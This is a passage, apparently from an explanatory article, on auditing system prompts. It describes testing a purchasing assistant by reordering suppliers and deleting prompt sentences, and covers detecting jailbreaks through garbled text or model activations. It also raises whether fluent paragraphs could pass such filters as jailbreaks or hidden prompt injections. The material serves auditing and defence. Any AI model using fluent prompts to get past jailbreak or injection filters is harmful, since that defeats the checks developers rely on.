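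The auditor needs to run the system as well, preferably with changes that would reveal a hidden effect. Suppose a purchasing assistant's prompt contains odd language about first impressions. The auditor could present the same suppliers in several orders to see whether the assistant simply picks the first one. The auditor could then delete one sentence of the prompt at a time and repeat the test to see which sentences make a difference. Doing this with the archivist prompt could show whether the fire and smoke mattered or only the request for brevity.

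These tests have to use the same model, settings and surrounding software as the real system. Most of the unrelated prompts lost their advantage on another model or benchmark, so a prompt that passes an audit on one model may behave differently after an upgrade.

Garbled text is easier to catch than fluent text. A person will notice it, and a filter can flag it as very improbable ordinary language. To catch jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse, Melamed, McCabe and Huang suggest a classifier that could detect garbled text from the model's activations before the model finishes processing the prompt. A fluent paragraph about a cave or a loom would pass a filter for improbable text. Batorski and colleagues did not test whether such paragraphs could work as jailbreaks or as harder-to-detect prompt injections, and list both as open questions.
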